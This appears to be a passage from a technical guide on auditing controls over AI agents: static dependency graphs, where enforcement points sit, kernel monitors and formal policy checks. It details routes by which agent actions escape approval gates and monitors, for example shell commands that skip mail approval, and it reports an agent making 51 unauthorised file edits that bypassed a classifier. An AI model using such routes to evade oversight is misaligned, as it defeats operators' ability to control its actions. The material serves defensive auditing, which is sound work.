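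Zhang and colleagues distinguished complete mediation, where at least one hook runs before every sensitive operation, from complete authorization, where every hook the operation requires runs first. Deleting a file from a folder, for instance, required three permissions. To test for complete authorization, they replaced the single "checked" label with one label for each hook. The same distinction applies to agents. Every outgoing email may pass through a filter that checks the recipient's address, but some may still reach the mail server without the approval that control B requires.

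The analysis produced 524 errors across four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Many involved functions that only initialised an object or counted its users, operations that need no permission. After the researchers identified these functions by hand and excluded them, 126 errors remained.

At least one was a real vulnerability. The kernel checked a file, then looked it up again before acting, and the second lookup could return a different file. Linux developers later fixed it. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the flaw, because both lookups return the same file in well-behaved programs. But the researchers did rely on earlier run-time tests to learn which permissions each operation required. In a companion paper, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) call the two approaches complementary.

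Another finding led to a change in the documentation. Linux had a hook for checking each read of a file, but a program that had mapped the file into memory could keep reading it without that check, even after the file's permissions changed. The Linux developers replied that checking every read was optional and not meant for mapped files, and the hook's documentation now explains this.

Even a run with no errors would not have proved complete mediation. The method covered a fixed list of object types, which left out global variables. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss errors when code copied an object out of a larger structure. The method also assumed that nothing could reach the kernel's data except through objects on the list.

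### The agent dependency graph

Linux at least contains the calls that such an analysis has to follow. An agent program often has no line where the research agent calls the mail function or the operations agent. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the harness, and give each agent a list of tools and a list of agents it may hand work to. The model chooses from these lists at run time, and the framework makes the call. A conventional extraction tool would find an agent's constructor and a list, but no connection between the agent and the tool.

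Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *AGENTFLOW*, which describes an analyser of that name (an unrelated policy language has also used it). The analyser recognises 143 constructs from five agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and has rules for what each one means. It traces names back to their definitions, so that an entry in an agent's tool list leads to the tool itself and to any approval setting attached to it. From these facts it builds an agent dependency graph, which has three parts:

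ADG = ⟨component graph, control-flow graph, data-flow graph⟩.

All three graphs share the same nodes, which represent agents, prompts, models, memory, capabilities (such as tools, MCP servers and skills), and control policies (such as approval gates and permission checks). The component graph records what each agent consists of, including its model, prompt and tools. The control-flow graph records where execution can go next. The data-flow graph records the paths information can take from prompts to agents, between agents and tools as arguments and results, between agents as messages, and in and out of shared memory.

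The control-flow graph comes from a set of transitions

T ⊆ A × (G ∪ {⊥}) × (A ∪ C),

where A is the set of agents, G the set of control policies, and C the set of capabilities. The symbol ⊥ stands for "no policy". A transition (a, g, t) means that execution can pass from agent a to target t through policy g, while (a, ⊥, t) means that it can pass directly. If the graph contains (operations agent, ⊥, mail tool), the framework will run the mail tool whenever the operations agent's model requests it, with no approval gate or other framework policy in between. That is an unguarded route.

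The transition can contain ⊥ even when a check exists, because AgentFlow models what frameworks define and would not include a check that a developer wrote by hand inside the mail tool. If the transition contains g, a policy is attached to the route, but that policy might approve everything.

### Control A as a query

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a small program much like the example company's, in which the mail tool always requires approval. With the company's shell added, the transitions are:

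- (research agent, ⊥, web search)
- (research agent, ⊥, operations agent)
- (operations agent, approval, mail tool)
- (operations agent, ⊥, shell)

The narrowest interpretation of control A concerns which agents can call the mail tool themselves:

Direct = {a ∈ A : (a, x, mail tool) ∈ T for some x ∈ G ∪ {⊥}}.

This set contains only the operations agent, so the control holds. A broader interpretation concerns which agents can set off a sequence of transitions that ends in an email:

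Reach = {a ∈ A : some chain of transitions leads from a to the mail tool}.

This set also contains the research agent, which can hand over to the operations agent. Control A therefore fails under the broader interpretation, even though the research agent has no mail tool and no line of code contradicts the documentation.

The right query depends on the control's purpose. If the company wants only one agent to hold the mail account's password, the direct query is enough. If it wants to keep web text from influencing outgoing email, the indirect route and the data-flow graph matter. In that graph, a message edge leads from the research agent to the operations agent, and an argument edge leads from the operations agent to the mail tool. The two agents in Wang and colleagues' program also share a stored session, so removing the handover message would still leave a data route from the research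 agent through memory to the operations agent.

Control B, which requires a person to approve every email, needs a different query. The auditor deletes every transition that passes through the approval policy and looks for any chain that still reaches the mail tool. There is none, so every route to the mail tool in the graph passes through the approval policy. But the graph doesn't represent what shell commands do, so the auditor has to list the shell as a second way of sending email. The query then finds (operations agent, ⊥, shell), and control B fails. Even with a good graph, the answer depends on a person's list of which tools can produce the effect.

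These queries should use the transitions themselves. AgentFlow also converts each guarded transition into two ordinary arrows, one from the agent to the policy and one from the policy to the target. If one approval policy covered both the research agent's search tool and the operations agent's mail tool, the arrows alone would appear to let the research agent reach the mail tool through the policy.

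### Inventories of agents and their tools

The first query above is close to one of Wang and colleagues' two applications, an agent bill of materials, though they did not run these queries themselves. An ordinary software bill of materials lists the packages in a program so that users can check, for example, whether any has a known flaw. For agents, it is also useful to record the connections between components, because a list of two agents and a mail tool does not show which agent has the tool.

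AgentFlow completed 98 of 100 sampled projects and listed 2,295 components and 1,008 connections between them, 403 of which linked an agent to a capability. A competing product listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or connections. Another listed 141 components and 22 relationships. These counts are better evidence of the kind of information each product reports than of its accuracy.

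An auditor would also have to read the inventory carefully, because the query Wang and colleagues define follows connections through other agents. The research agent's entry would therefore include the mail tool. This suits the broad interpretation of control A, but the narrow interpretation needs only the tools attached directly to each agent.

In a separate comparison, AgentFlow analysed 59 of 60 projects and found 314 capabilities but only 60 control policies. One policy can cover several tools, so these counts don't show how many tools are unguarded. They suggest, though, that many agent programs have few controls for this kind of graph to find.

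### What the analysers found in real programs

The other application looks for what Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-tool risks. The query reports a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool when information from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can reach the tool, and the agent supplies the tool's arguments. AgentFlow ran it on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, taking a median of 14 seconds per project. It reported 4,357 findings across 238 projects, or 4.4% of the total. The most common risk, found in 129 projects, was that a tool could send something outside the system.

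The paper's abstract refers to 238 risks, but 238 is the number of projects the query matched. The query ignores control policies, so a match doesn't mean that a route is unguarded. For example, the query could match a project whose mail tool has a flawless approval gate.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the route was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed. Some of these tools could only read a database, and others were restricted calculators. The graph therefore seldom caused a false alarm. The researchers also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reported risk, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine. At that rate, the risks missed across a large group of such agents could easily outnumber those AgentFlow found, so a project's absence from the 238 is weak evidence that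 it is safe.

Since AgentFlow cannot recognise a developer's handwritten checks, an auditor needs another way to find them. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) starts from each sensitive operation in the code, such as deleting a file or running a command, and searches the surrounding code for signs of a safeguard, including lists of permitted values, restrictions on file paths, and authentication checks. Across 67 agent projects, its analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations and possible safeguards for 3,075 of them (12.9%). The share was 51.3% for file deletion and 1.4% for calls to external tools.

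The other 87% are not necessarily unprotected. Many of the operations may have no connection to an agent, and the analyser found evidence that an agent's input or another outside value could influence the operation in only 41% of cases. The analyser also searches only nearby code, so it can miss a check made earlier in the program. Cui also cautions that a visible safeguard may be incomplete or ineffective. When Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests, 20 had adequate protection under the test conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting further investigation. The sample was not random, but it shows why finding a sensitive operation in the code is only a starting point for an audit.

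Other analysers use similar methods to check different properties. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), for example, looks for loops in which an agent could repeat costly or irreversible actions without an effective limit. A company that documents a maximum number of steps would need this kind of analysis, because the code may not apply that limit to every loop.

### What the source code leaves out

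Some connections do not exist until the program runs. An MCP server, for example, may change the tools it offers an agent. Programs can also choose a function by a name computed at run time, which is called dynamic dispatch. Wang and colleagues attribute some of AgentFlow's nine misses to tools that programs attached dynamically, and others to developers' own wrappers around commands. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes how an agent may also rewrite its own instructions, memory or code during a run, so the program that later acts may not be the one an auditor analysed.

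Third-party components are often opaque as well. The mail tool is a single node in the graph. If its server runs on another company's machines, the auditor can confirm that the agent program requests approval before calling it, but can't confirm what the server does with the message afterwards. Closed products are harder still to audit because outsiders don't have the source code. Wang and colleagues analyse only programs that developers build with frameworks, and exclude finished products such as Claude Code.

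The code may also not show which accounts and privileges a program runs with. Cui's analyser was designed to record explicit evidence of privileges and found none in any of the 67 projects. Control A could therefore pass every query above and still fail in the deployed system if both agents use the same key for the mail server. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes a tool called Archer, which compares a written deployment plan with facts from a running Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that software manages together. This brings the comparison closer to the deployed system, but measuring which actions pass through a check is a separate task.

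Finally, no analyser can predict what a model will do, so AgentFlow includes every transition that the program permits, even if the model would never choose it. Wang and colleagues list this over-approximation as a limitation because it can cause false alarms, but it is the right choice for verifying a control. If a graph contained every possible route and none led from the research agent to the mail tool, control A would hold however badly the model behaved. Checking routes that no model takes uses some of the auditor's time, but that is better than missing a route and judging a broken control sound. AgentFlow can still miss routes in code that it fails to recognise.

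## Does every action pass through an enforcement point?

In the example company, control B fails because email sent from the shell never crosses the approval gate on the mail tool.

A control can evaluate only actions that pass through the point where it is installed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) names three places to intercept an action. A hook inside the agent framework has the most information about the agent, but each framework needs its own version. A relay between the harness and its tool servers receives structured messages from any framework, but only about tool calls. A proxy on the connection to the model's provider has to reconstruct the calls from raw traffic. When several agents share a process, the proxy also needs extra context to identify which one is acting, so it is a poor place to enforce control A, which lets only one of the two agents send email.

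The operating system's kernel is a fourth place, though the paper calls these three the only ones. The kernel handles file writes, network connections and program starts directly, while the other three handle messages about actions.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure how much each placement covers. They began by listing the paths by which a model's decision can turn into an effect, and arrived at 15:

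- **Inside the harness:** tools whose effects stay in the harness's memory, and file or network operations that the harness's own process performs directly.
- **Programs the harness starts:** those that finish within the tool call, and those that keep running afterwards.
- **Other network traffic:** direct connections, and requests to a local service that acts on them or passes them on.
- **Calls to tool servers:** over HTTP, through a child process's input and output streams (known as stdio), over another local channel, or from inside another tool.
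- **Delegation:** to another agent, or to a scheduler that does the work later.
- **Effects without an ordinary tool call:** a harness acting directly on the model's text, protocol requests other than tool calls, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

They then identified eight placements, from no control at all to the kernel, and worked out what should happen to each path under each one. A path is *checked* if it crosses an enforcement point. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a firewall that drops direct connections. If neither happens, it is *bypassed*. Some outcomes depend on how a company has set up its system. Counting the outcomes gives this table:

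| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Contents of each request |
| The same, with direct outgoing traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Contents of each request |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Contents of each request |
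| Harness permission rules | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permission rules and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

The table counts kinds of path rather than actions, so a plain gateway that covers one path in 15 may still check almost all of an agent's actions if the agent does nearly everything through HTTP tool servers. The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models that proposed and criticised candidates, and they do not prove that it is complete.

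Some entries may also not fit a particular product. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of direct operations, which harness permission rules supposedly never check. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asks for approval by default before it modifies files. An auditor should therefore redetermine the outcomes for the harness being audited.

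### How guardscope measures coverage

The researchers' software, also called guardscope, works in two stages. The first analyses a control's source code to establish whether the control can block actions or only observe them, which kinds of action it can interpret, and where it can be placed. For each of the 15 paths, a checklist specifies what the control would have to intercept and what code would count as evidence. The verdict is checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, with a reference to the relevant source file. This stage also produces the settings needed to install the control in a test system.

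The second stage runs that test system, beginning with a readiness test. guardscope sends an action that the control's policy must deny, and proceeds only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. A control can take time to begin enforcing after its program starts, and without this test, actions sent during that time would wrongly count as bypassed.

guardscope then replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no model involved. Every run therefore performs the same actions, and the results don't depend on what a model happens to attempt. The 15 actions don't correspond one to one with the 15 paths.

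During the replay, a separate sensor records kernel events using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. guardscope uses the sensor's record as the ground truth and checks the control's own records against it. An independent record is necessary because a control's log contains nothing about actions that never reached the control. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that the agent application's logs can also omit what generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes do.

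In the last step, guardscope compares the control's decision records with the kernel events. Each tool call carries an identifier that the control must copy into its decision record, so that guardscope can detect invented entries. If the kernel events show that an action took effect but it has no decision record, guardscope counts it as bypassed. If the control reports a denial, guardscope checks that there is no corresponding kernel event, which would also expose a denied action that ran anyway. When the sensor is unavailable, guardscope labels all its results as self-reported and unverified.

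### What the measurements found

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with a harness called Pi. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was a research system called ActPlane. Seven of the 15 replayed actions were tool calls made over HTTP or stdio. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials.

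The plain gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct outgoing traffic also prevented the two direct connections, as the kernel events confirmed. Harness permission rules combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation.

ActPlane also checked seven actions, which were nearly all the ones that the harness and gateway had missed. It allowed six and killed one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action, which fell into a documented gap in its hooks (the points in the kernel where it receives events). Together, the two runs covered 14 of the 15 actions. Nobody tested the two controls in one system, but the figures support the researchers' advice to combine harness and kernel controls.

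The researchers write that their runs confirmed the outcomes they had derived for the kinds of action tested, including the kernel outcomes. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they derived that a kernel control would check both HTTP and stdio tool calls, and ActPlane checked neither. They treat 13 paths as the most a kernel control can cover, with actual coverage depending on the hooks a product installs. On that reading, the run shows how far a real control can fall short of what its position permits. A buyer who learns only that a product "enforces in the kernel" therefore knows the most it could cover, but not which paths it actually checks.

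The 15 actions tested only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, stdio tool calls, direct operations and direct connections. The results for the other 11 paths, and every entry that depends on setup, come from reasoning alone. According to one untested entry, harness permission rules check programs that start and finish within a tool call, which would include most shell commands. In the runs, though, process starts bypassed those rules, presumably because the test started the processes directly and not through a shell tool. The measurements therefore don't show whether the harness would check the operations agent's shell commands, which matters a great deal for the example company.

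The plain gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, and five of the placements produced the same counts on two types of processor. ActPlane failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, so an organisation would want to rerun the readiness test each time it updates its servers.

"Checked" also doesn't mean correctly decided, which is a matter of the control's policy and not its position.

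### Why combining controls outside the kernel adds detail but little coverage

Let C(d) be the set of paths that placement d checks. Two placements together check

C(d₁) ∪ C(d₂),

so the second adds coverage only if it checks something that the first does not. A plain gateway checks HTTP tool calls. Even the most extensive gateway in the table checks only three kinds of call to tool servers, and harness permission rules already check all three, along with in-memory tools and programs that finish within a tool call. The union is still five paths.

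The gateway provides a second record of the same call. The harness records the session and the tool that the agent requested, and the gateway records the request as it was transmitted, so comparing them could reveal that something changed the call on the way. But five paths pass through no enforcement point outside the kernel, and adding more gateways would not check any of them: direct operations by the harness's process, requests to a local service, scheduled work, programs that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

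Toyoda and colleagues conclude that such combinations add information but no coverage. That is right for those five paths but slightly too strong in general. In their own analysis, a plain gateway checks tool calls made from inside other tools, and protocol requests that aren't tool calls, if the company sets it up suitably. Harness rules miss both. Yet the paper lists both as bypassed when a gateway and harness rules work together, which looks like an oversight.

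Blocking direct traffic also helps, although it isn't a policy check. Where an approval gate relies on developers to route every tool through it, *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes having the operating system force network traffic through the gate. Combining the kernel with harness rules adds far more, because the harness checks in-memory tools, the one path the kernel cannot check. Together they could check 14 paths, with only scheduled work depending on setup.

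### Why kernel events lack the meaning of a tool call

The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about what an action means. When an agent sends an email, the kernel's events show only that a certain process connected to a certain address and sent some data. They don't identify the tool, the agent or the purpose. Toyoda and colleagues report that their sensor records no message contents and includes unrelated processes on the same machine.

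The kernel is a natural place to enforce the example company's control C, which limits shell commands to one folder and certain hosts, because kernel events contain folders and network addresses. For control B, a kernel control could stop every connection to the mail service, but it could not show an approver the email. For control A, it could distinguish the two agents only if they ran as separate processes.

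*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controls on agents' actions, similarly accepts kernel controls for fixed prohibitions on files, addresses and operations, but does not accept them alone for decisions that depend on the user's intent or on earlier events in the session. For those decisions, it recommends kernel controls as a backstop to a control that has this information. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the opposite weakness, in which a tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then do something else once it is running. It proposes using the tool call to list what the tool should need, and installing that list in the kernel before the tool starts.

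Another way to supply the missing meaning is to start with the user's request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which captures the request from the agent's traffic to its model. Argus accepts text as the user's only if the same text arrived through a channel such as the keyboard, so instructions on a web page cannot pass as the user's. A model lists the files and hosts that the request names and what the user wants done with each, and the kernel permits those operations. A second model judges risky operations that no permission covers.

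Argus holds risky operations until it has a decision. These include network transmissions, changes to files outside the working folder, and deletions of files that existed before the session. Its kernel hooks run just before the operation and receive the kernel's own record of the target, so a program cannot substitute another target after the check. This addresses the repeated-lookup flaw Zhang and colleagues found in Linux.

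Kernel monitors can lose events when activity is heavy, which would leave gaps in both a log and a control. If Argus cannot record an operation that needs a decision, it denies the operation. If its decision program stops, any processes Argus was holding stay paused. Argus lets file reads and program starts proceed and checks them afterwards, so it only monitors those operations and is not an enforcement point for them.

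Argus had a mean defence success rate of 74.1% across four models, ranging from 61.1% to 100%, on a benchmark that Kashyap and colleagues scored from kernel events. A control can evidently be well placed in the kernel and still fail to stop an attack.

### ActPlane and rules that follow data

ActPlane, the kernel control in the guardscope measurements, takes its rules from agents and their operators. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined which rules a kernel control could apply. In the instruction files of 64 popular projects, they found 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on an agent's actions. About 29% could be checked from a single operating-system event and 16% from a sequence of events, such as running the tests before saving a change. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style. Even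 a kernel control that checked every event could therefore apply fewer than half of these rules.

That is still far more than the 4 to 16% of security rules that Yan matched to a built-in control in Claude Code. But Zheng and colleagues counted rules of every kind and relied on an agent to fill in what the rules left out. Only about a quarter of the rules whose violations a system could observe specified the exact commands and paths.

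An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation, an effect, any condition about earlier events, and a reason to give the agent. The effect can be "block", which refuses the operation before it happens, "kill", which ends the process after it performs the operation, or "notify", which only sends the agent a message.

To follow data through a series of operations, ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. Write L(x) for the labels on x. When process p reads file f, the system updates the process's labels:

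L(p) ← L(p) ∪ L(f).

When the process writes to another file g, the labels pass on:

L(g) ← L(g) ∪ L(p).

The company could use this for control D, which keeps the inventory file from leaving. It would label the file and forbid any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. If a script copied the file under a new name, the copy would have the same label, whereas a check that looked for the original name in a tool call would miss the copy.

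Labels of this kind spread quickly. Kashyap and colleagues explain that in Argus, which has a similar scheme, a tool's output returns to the agent's process, so the agent and every program it later starts acquire the label. Argus then lets those processes send data only to destinations that are in the user's request or that its second model approves. Without those exceptions, the company would again have to stop most of the agent's outgoing traffic to protect the inventory file.

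ActPlane lets an agent add rules while it runs, but not weaken those it inherits. If D is a group of processes with its own policy, its rules are

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D).

Zheng and colleagues also guarantee that the system checks every event delivered to a configured hook. This is narrower than complete mediation because it doesn't cover effects that have no hook. The guarantee depends on the kernel engine and the inherited policy. The program that translates rules is outside the trusted computing base, so faults in it can weaken only the agent's own rules.

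A test compared ActPlane with three systems that checked tool calls, using 190 recorded sequences of actions prepared from 38 rules. In 114 of these sequences, the agent broke a rule, in equal numbers through a direct tool call, through a script, or through another file it had prepared. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the other three systems detected between 34% and 40%.

The difference came mainly from indirect violations. All the systems performed comparably on direct ones, so ActPlane's advantage would be smaller for an agent that seldom acts indirectly. Most of ActPlane's errors came from badly translated rules. After an agent revised the rules using evidence from the missed violations, detection rose to 94.7%. This was measured on the same sequences, so it is weak evidence of how the revised rules would perform on others.

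The experiment also measured the effect of giving an agent the reason for a refusal. Without explanations, the same kernel engine detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of those cases. With explanations, the agent complied in 97.7%. The refusal alone showed that an operation had failed, but not which rule the agent had broken or how to comply.

In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of them. The other 28 included harmful chat messages, unsafe file contents, and changes inside a service, such as to a database record. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a demanding software build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown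 stayed below 8.4%. The gaps in its hooks are therefore a stronger objection to kernel enforcement than the slowdown.

### Actions that a control exempts by design

An action can pass through the right part of a system and still skip the documented check. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier stands in for the human approver, but Anthropic describes three tiers of actions, and only the third goes to the classifier. The first tier is read-only tools and actions the user has already allowed. The second is file edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control and checking them would slow routine coding. The third is everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

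In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences by giving 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting out-of-date stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the classifier, and 51 of those edits affected things the user had not authorised it to change.

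Nearly all of those 51 edits occurred in one kind of task, where the usual command was unavailable and the agent instead edited the file that recorded the stored objects. Ji and colleagues found that the agent was using the most natural tool available, and they found no attempt at evasion. Reviewing changes later makes sense for source code but gives less protection when a file controls a live system. The researchers had placed such files in the project folder, so the 36.8% figure applies to their test and not to everyday coding.

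The classifier also received 64 unauthorised actions and wrongly allowed them. Extending it to file edits could therefore have stopped at most 51 of the 115 unauthorised actions that went ahead. If an audit reported only the total, readers could not tell whether to extend the classifier to more actions or make its decisions more accurate.

Whether an action was "checked" also depends on which enforcement point is meant. Claude Code's harness processes every file edit and applies a rule that allows it, so each edit arguably passes through an enforcement point, but not through the classifier. An organisation that documents "a classifier reviews the agent's changes" therefore has to measure what share of changes the classifier reviews.

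### Counting paths before claiming complete mediation

Some organisations first run a control in observation mode, where it records what it would have decided without stopping anything. According to *ZeroGate* (2026), this can reveal missing connections but cannot show that the control prevents effects. Before claiming enforcement, an operator should attempt the protected operation directly with the agent's actual credentials. The operator should also stop the gate and confirm that no other component can carry out the operation. The claimed coverage should exclude routes that the control only observes or does not cover.

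A claim can change a great deal when someone counts the routes again. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes an experimental operating system whose kernel contains a gateway for agents' tool calls. Agents run as confined programs that can reach the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel provides. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all of 123 paths. For the July 2026 revision, Son rebuilt the test that enumerates the paths and withdrew the claim. The new count was 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43:

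| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No decision needed | Not yet gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to confined agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no decision either read descriptive information or reach nothing that the gateway governs. The other six store or fetch data or pass messages, and Son has scheduled them for a later version. The gateway's coverage could be reported as 73% of all paths, 88% of the 49 that need a decision, or 100% of the functions and MCP tools, so readers need the list of paths to interpret any of these percentages. Son now makes only the last claim and discloses the six gaps.

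The evidence for the 20 MCP tools is also weaker than a guardscope measurement. Son requested a gateway decision on each tool without running it, which shows that the gateway can evaluate all 20. Son argues from the code that no real call bypasses the gateway, because the function that reaches the tools is hidden from agents and its only public wrapper always calls the gateway. Son also ran some calls from start to finish, but compared them only with counters inside the gateway. Comparing them with an independent record of kernel events would have tested whether anything took effect without changing those counters.

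## Does the policy check reach the right decision?

Sending every email through a policy check achieves little if the check reaches the wrong decision. For example, Claude Code's old list of exempt commands wrongly included one network utility.

A check can decide correctly only if it has the information the control depends on. In the example company, control A lets only the operations agent send email, so the check needs the caller's identity and the tool's name. Control B requires evidence that a person approved this particular email. Control D, which keeps the inventory file inside the company, depends on where the outgoing text came from, and no field of an ordinary tool call contains that.

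### What a policy can refer to

The simplest policies refer to a tool's name and its arguments. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a recipient that matches a given address. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

Since the right permissions depend on the task, a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent passes each proposed policy P′ to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a logical formula or establishes that there are none. The solver determines whether

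A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy change takes effect at once if the solver finds that it adds no permissions. Otherwise it needs approval. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's name on a messaging service, the model might restrict messages to that name, which needs no approval. If a hostile email caused the model to add permission to send email, the solver would detect the new permission, and the change would need approval. Permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker completely misleads the model.

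This guarantee doesn't show that the initial permissions were right, and Progent's main results don't measure the guarantee. The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as banking and email, in which some of the text agents read contains hostile instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, but the researchers had set the approver to accept every expansion of the permissions, to imitate a careless user. The improvement must therefore have come from the content of the policies. The initial policies alone lowered the rate to 2.5%.

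Progent could enforce control A by giving each agent its own policy, but it could not fully enforce control D because a rule that checks arguments cannot detect the inventory after a script has rearranged it.

Both control B and control D depend on earlier events. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Adapted to control B, one of the researchers' examples would be:

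Deny(a) :- SendEmail(a), not HasApproval(a).

This blocks action a if it sends email and the events behind it include no approval. Control D needs a label that passes from event to event, which takes three rules:

1. An event that brings in the inventory's contents carries the label.
2. An event also carries the label if it depends on another event that carries it.
3. FORGE blocks any action that carries the label and sends data outside the company.

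The second rule refers to itself, so the label can pass along a chain of any length, including from one agent to another.

Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so gaps in the graph affect these two policies differently. FORGE blocks a legitimate email if the edge from an approval is missing, but lets the leak through if the edge from the inventory is missing. An auditor should determine whether gaps would make each rule block legitimate actions or allow prohibited ones.

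Palumbo and colleagues also ran two policies on the same monitor, which separates the quality of a policy from the quality of its enforcement. One policy refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. On AgentDojo, with the user's request repeated to the agent after each batch of tool results, they obtained these averages:

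| Runtime policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Refuse after untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Check the request and the target's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The two policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but agents completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the second. FORGE applied each policy as written, so neither result reflects a fault in FORGE.

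A good policy can also improve an agent's work. In simulated airline customer service, where the rules cover matters such as refunds and baggage, agents using FORGE completed 81.5% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for agents that only had the rules in their prompt, though one of the three models did slightly worse with FORGE. In a system where several agents consulted a medicines database, they accessed it 40 times without the required approval over 15 trials without FORGE. FORGE prevented all of these accesses, and the answers remained correct in every trial. Its policy tied each approval to one session of one agent, so an approval from an earlier session did not count.

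### Checking a policy against every possible request

A solver can check a policy against every possible request at once, which nobody could do by hand. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy language from Amazon Web Services that makes this practical. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids requests according to who is asking, what they want to do, which resource it affects, and the circumstances. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does.

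Suppose a to-do list application lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, but a separate policy forbids interns from creating lists. A developer combines the two policies into one. To check the change, Cedar translates both versions into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a request r for which

old(r) ≠ new(r).

The analysis finds that the new policy stops interns from seeing their own lists, which they could do before. The developer accidentally excluded interns from viewing lists as well as creating them. Limiting the exclusion to creating lists fixes the mistake.

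Cutler and colleagues restricted the language so that the analysis misses no differences, reports no false ones, and can always reach an answer in principle. In their tests, translating and solving each question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

The company could express control A as a claim about all requests:

for every request r, if caller(r) is the research agent and action(r) is sending email, then decision(r) is deny.

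A proof of this claim would cover every recipient and message. But caller(r) is whatever identity the harness supplies to Cedar. If the harness attached the operations agent's identity to both agents' requests, the proof would still be valid, but the research agent could send email.

Other proofs concern the language rather than one company's policy. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of their proofs shows that a forbid policy overrides every permit whenever its conditions are true. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) adds that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation. If an error disabled the forbid policy behind control A and a broader permit matched, the email would go out without contradicting the theorem. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance, so an auditor should confirm that the company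 uses it.

A proof checker can also expose a claim that is slightly too strong. Progent lets an organisation set general rules G, which apply before the policy P for the current task. Writing A(G, P) for the calls that the two allow together, Shi and colleagues state that

A(G, P) ⊆ A(G).

This does not follow from their algorithm. When no rule in G matches a call, Progent checks P, which may allow it. The call is then in the first set but not the second. The algorithm does guarantee that P cannot allow a call that G explicitly forbids, which is probably what most organisations want.

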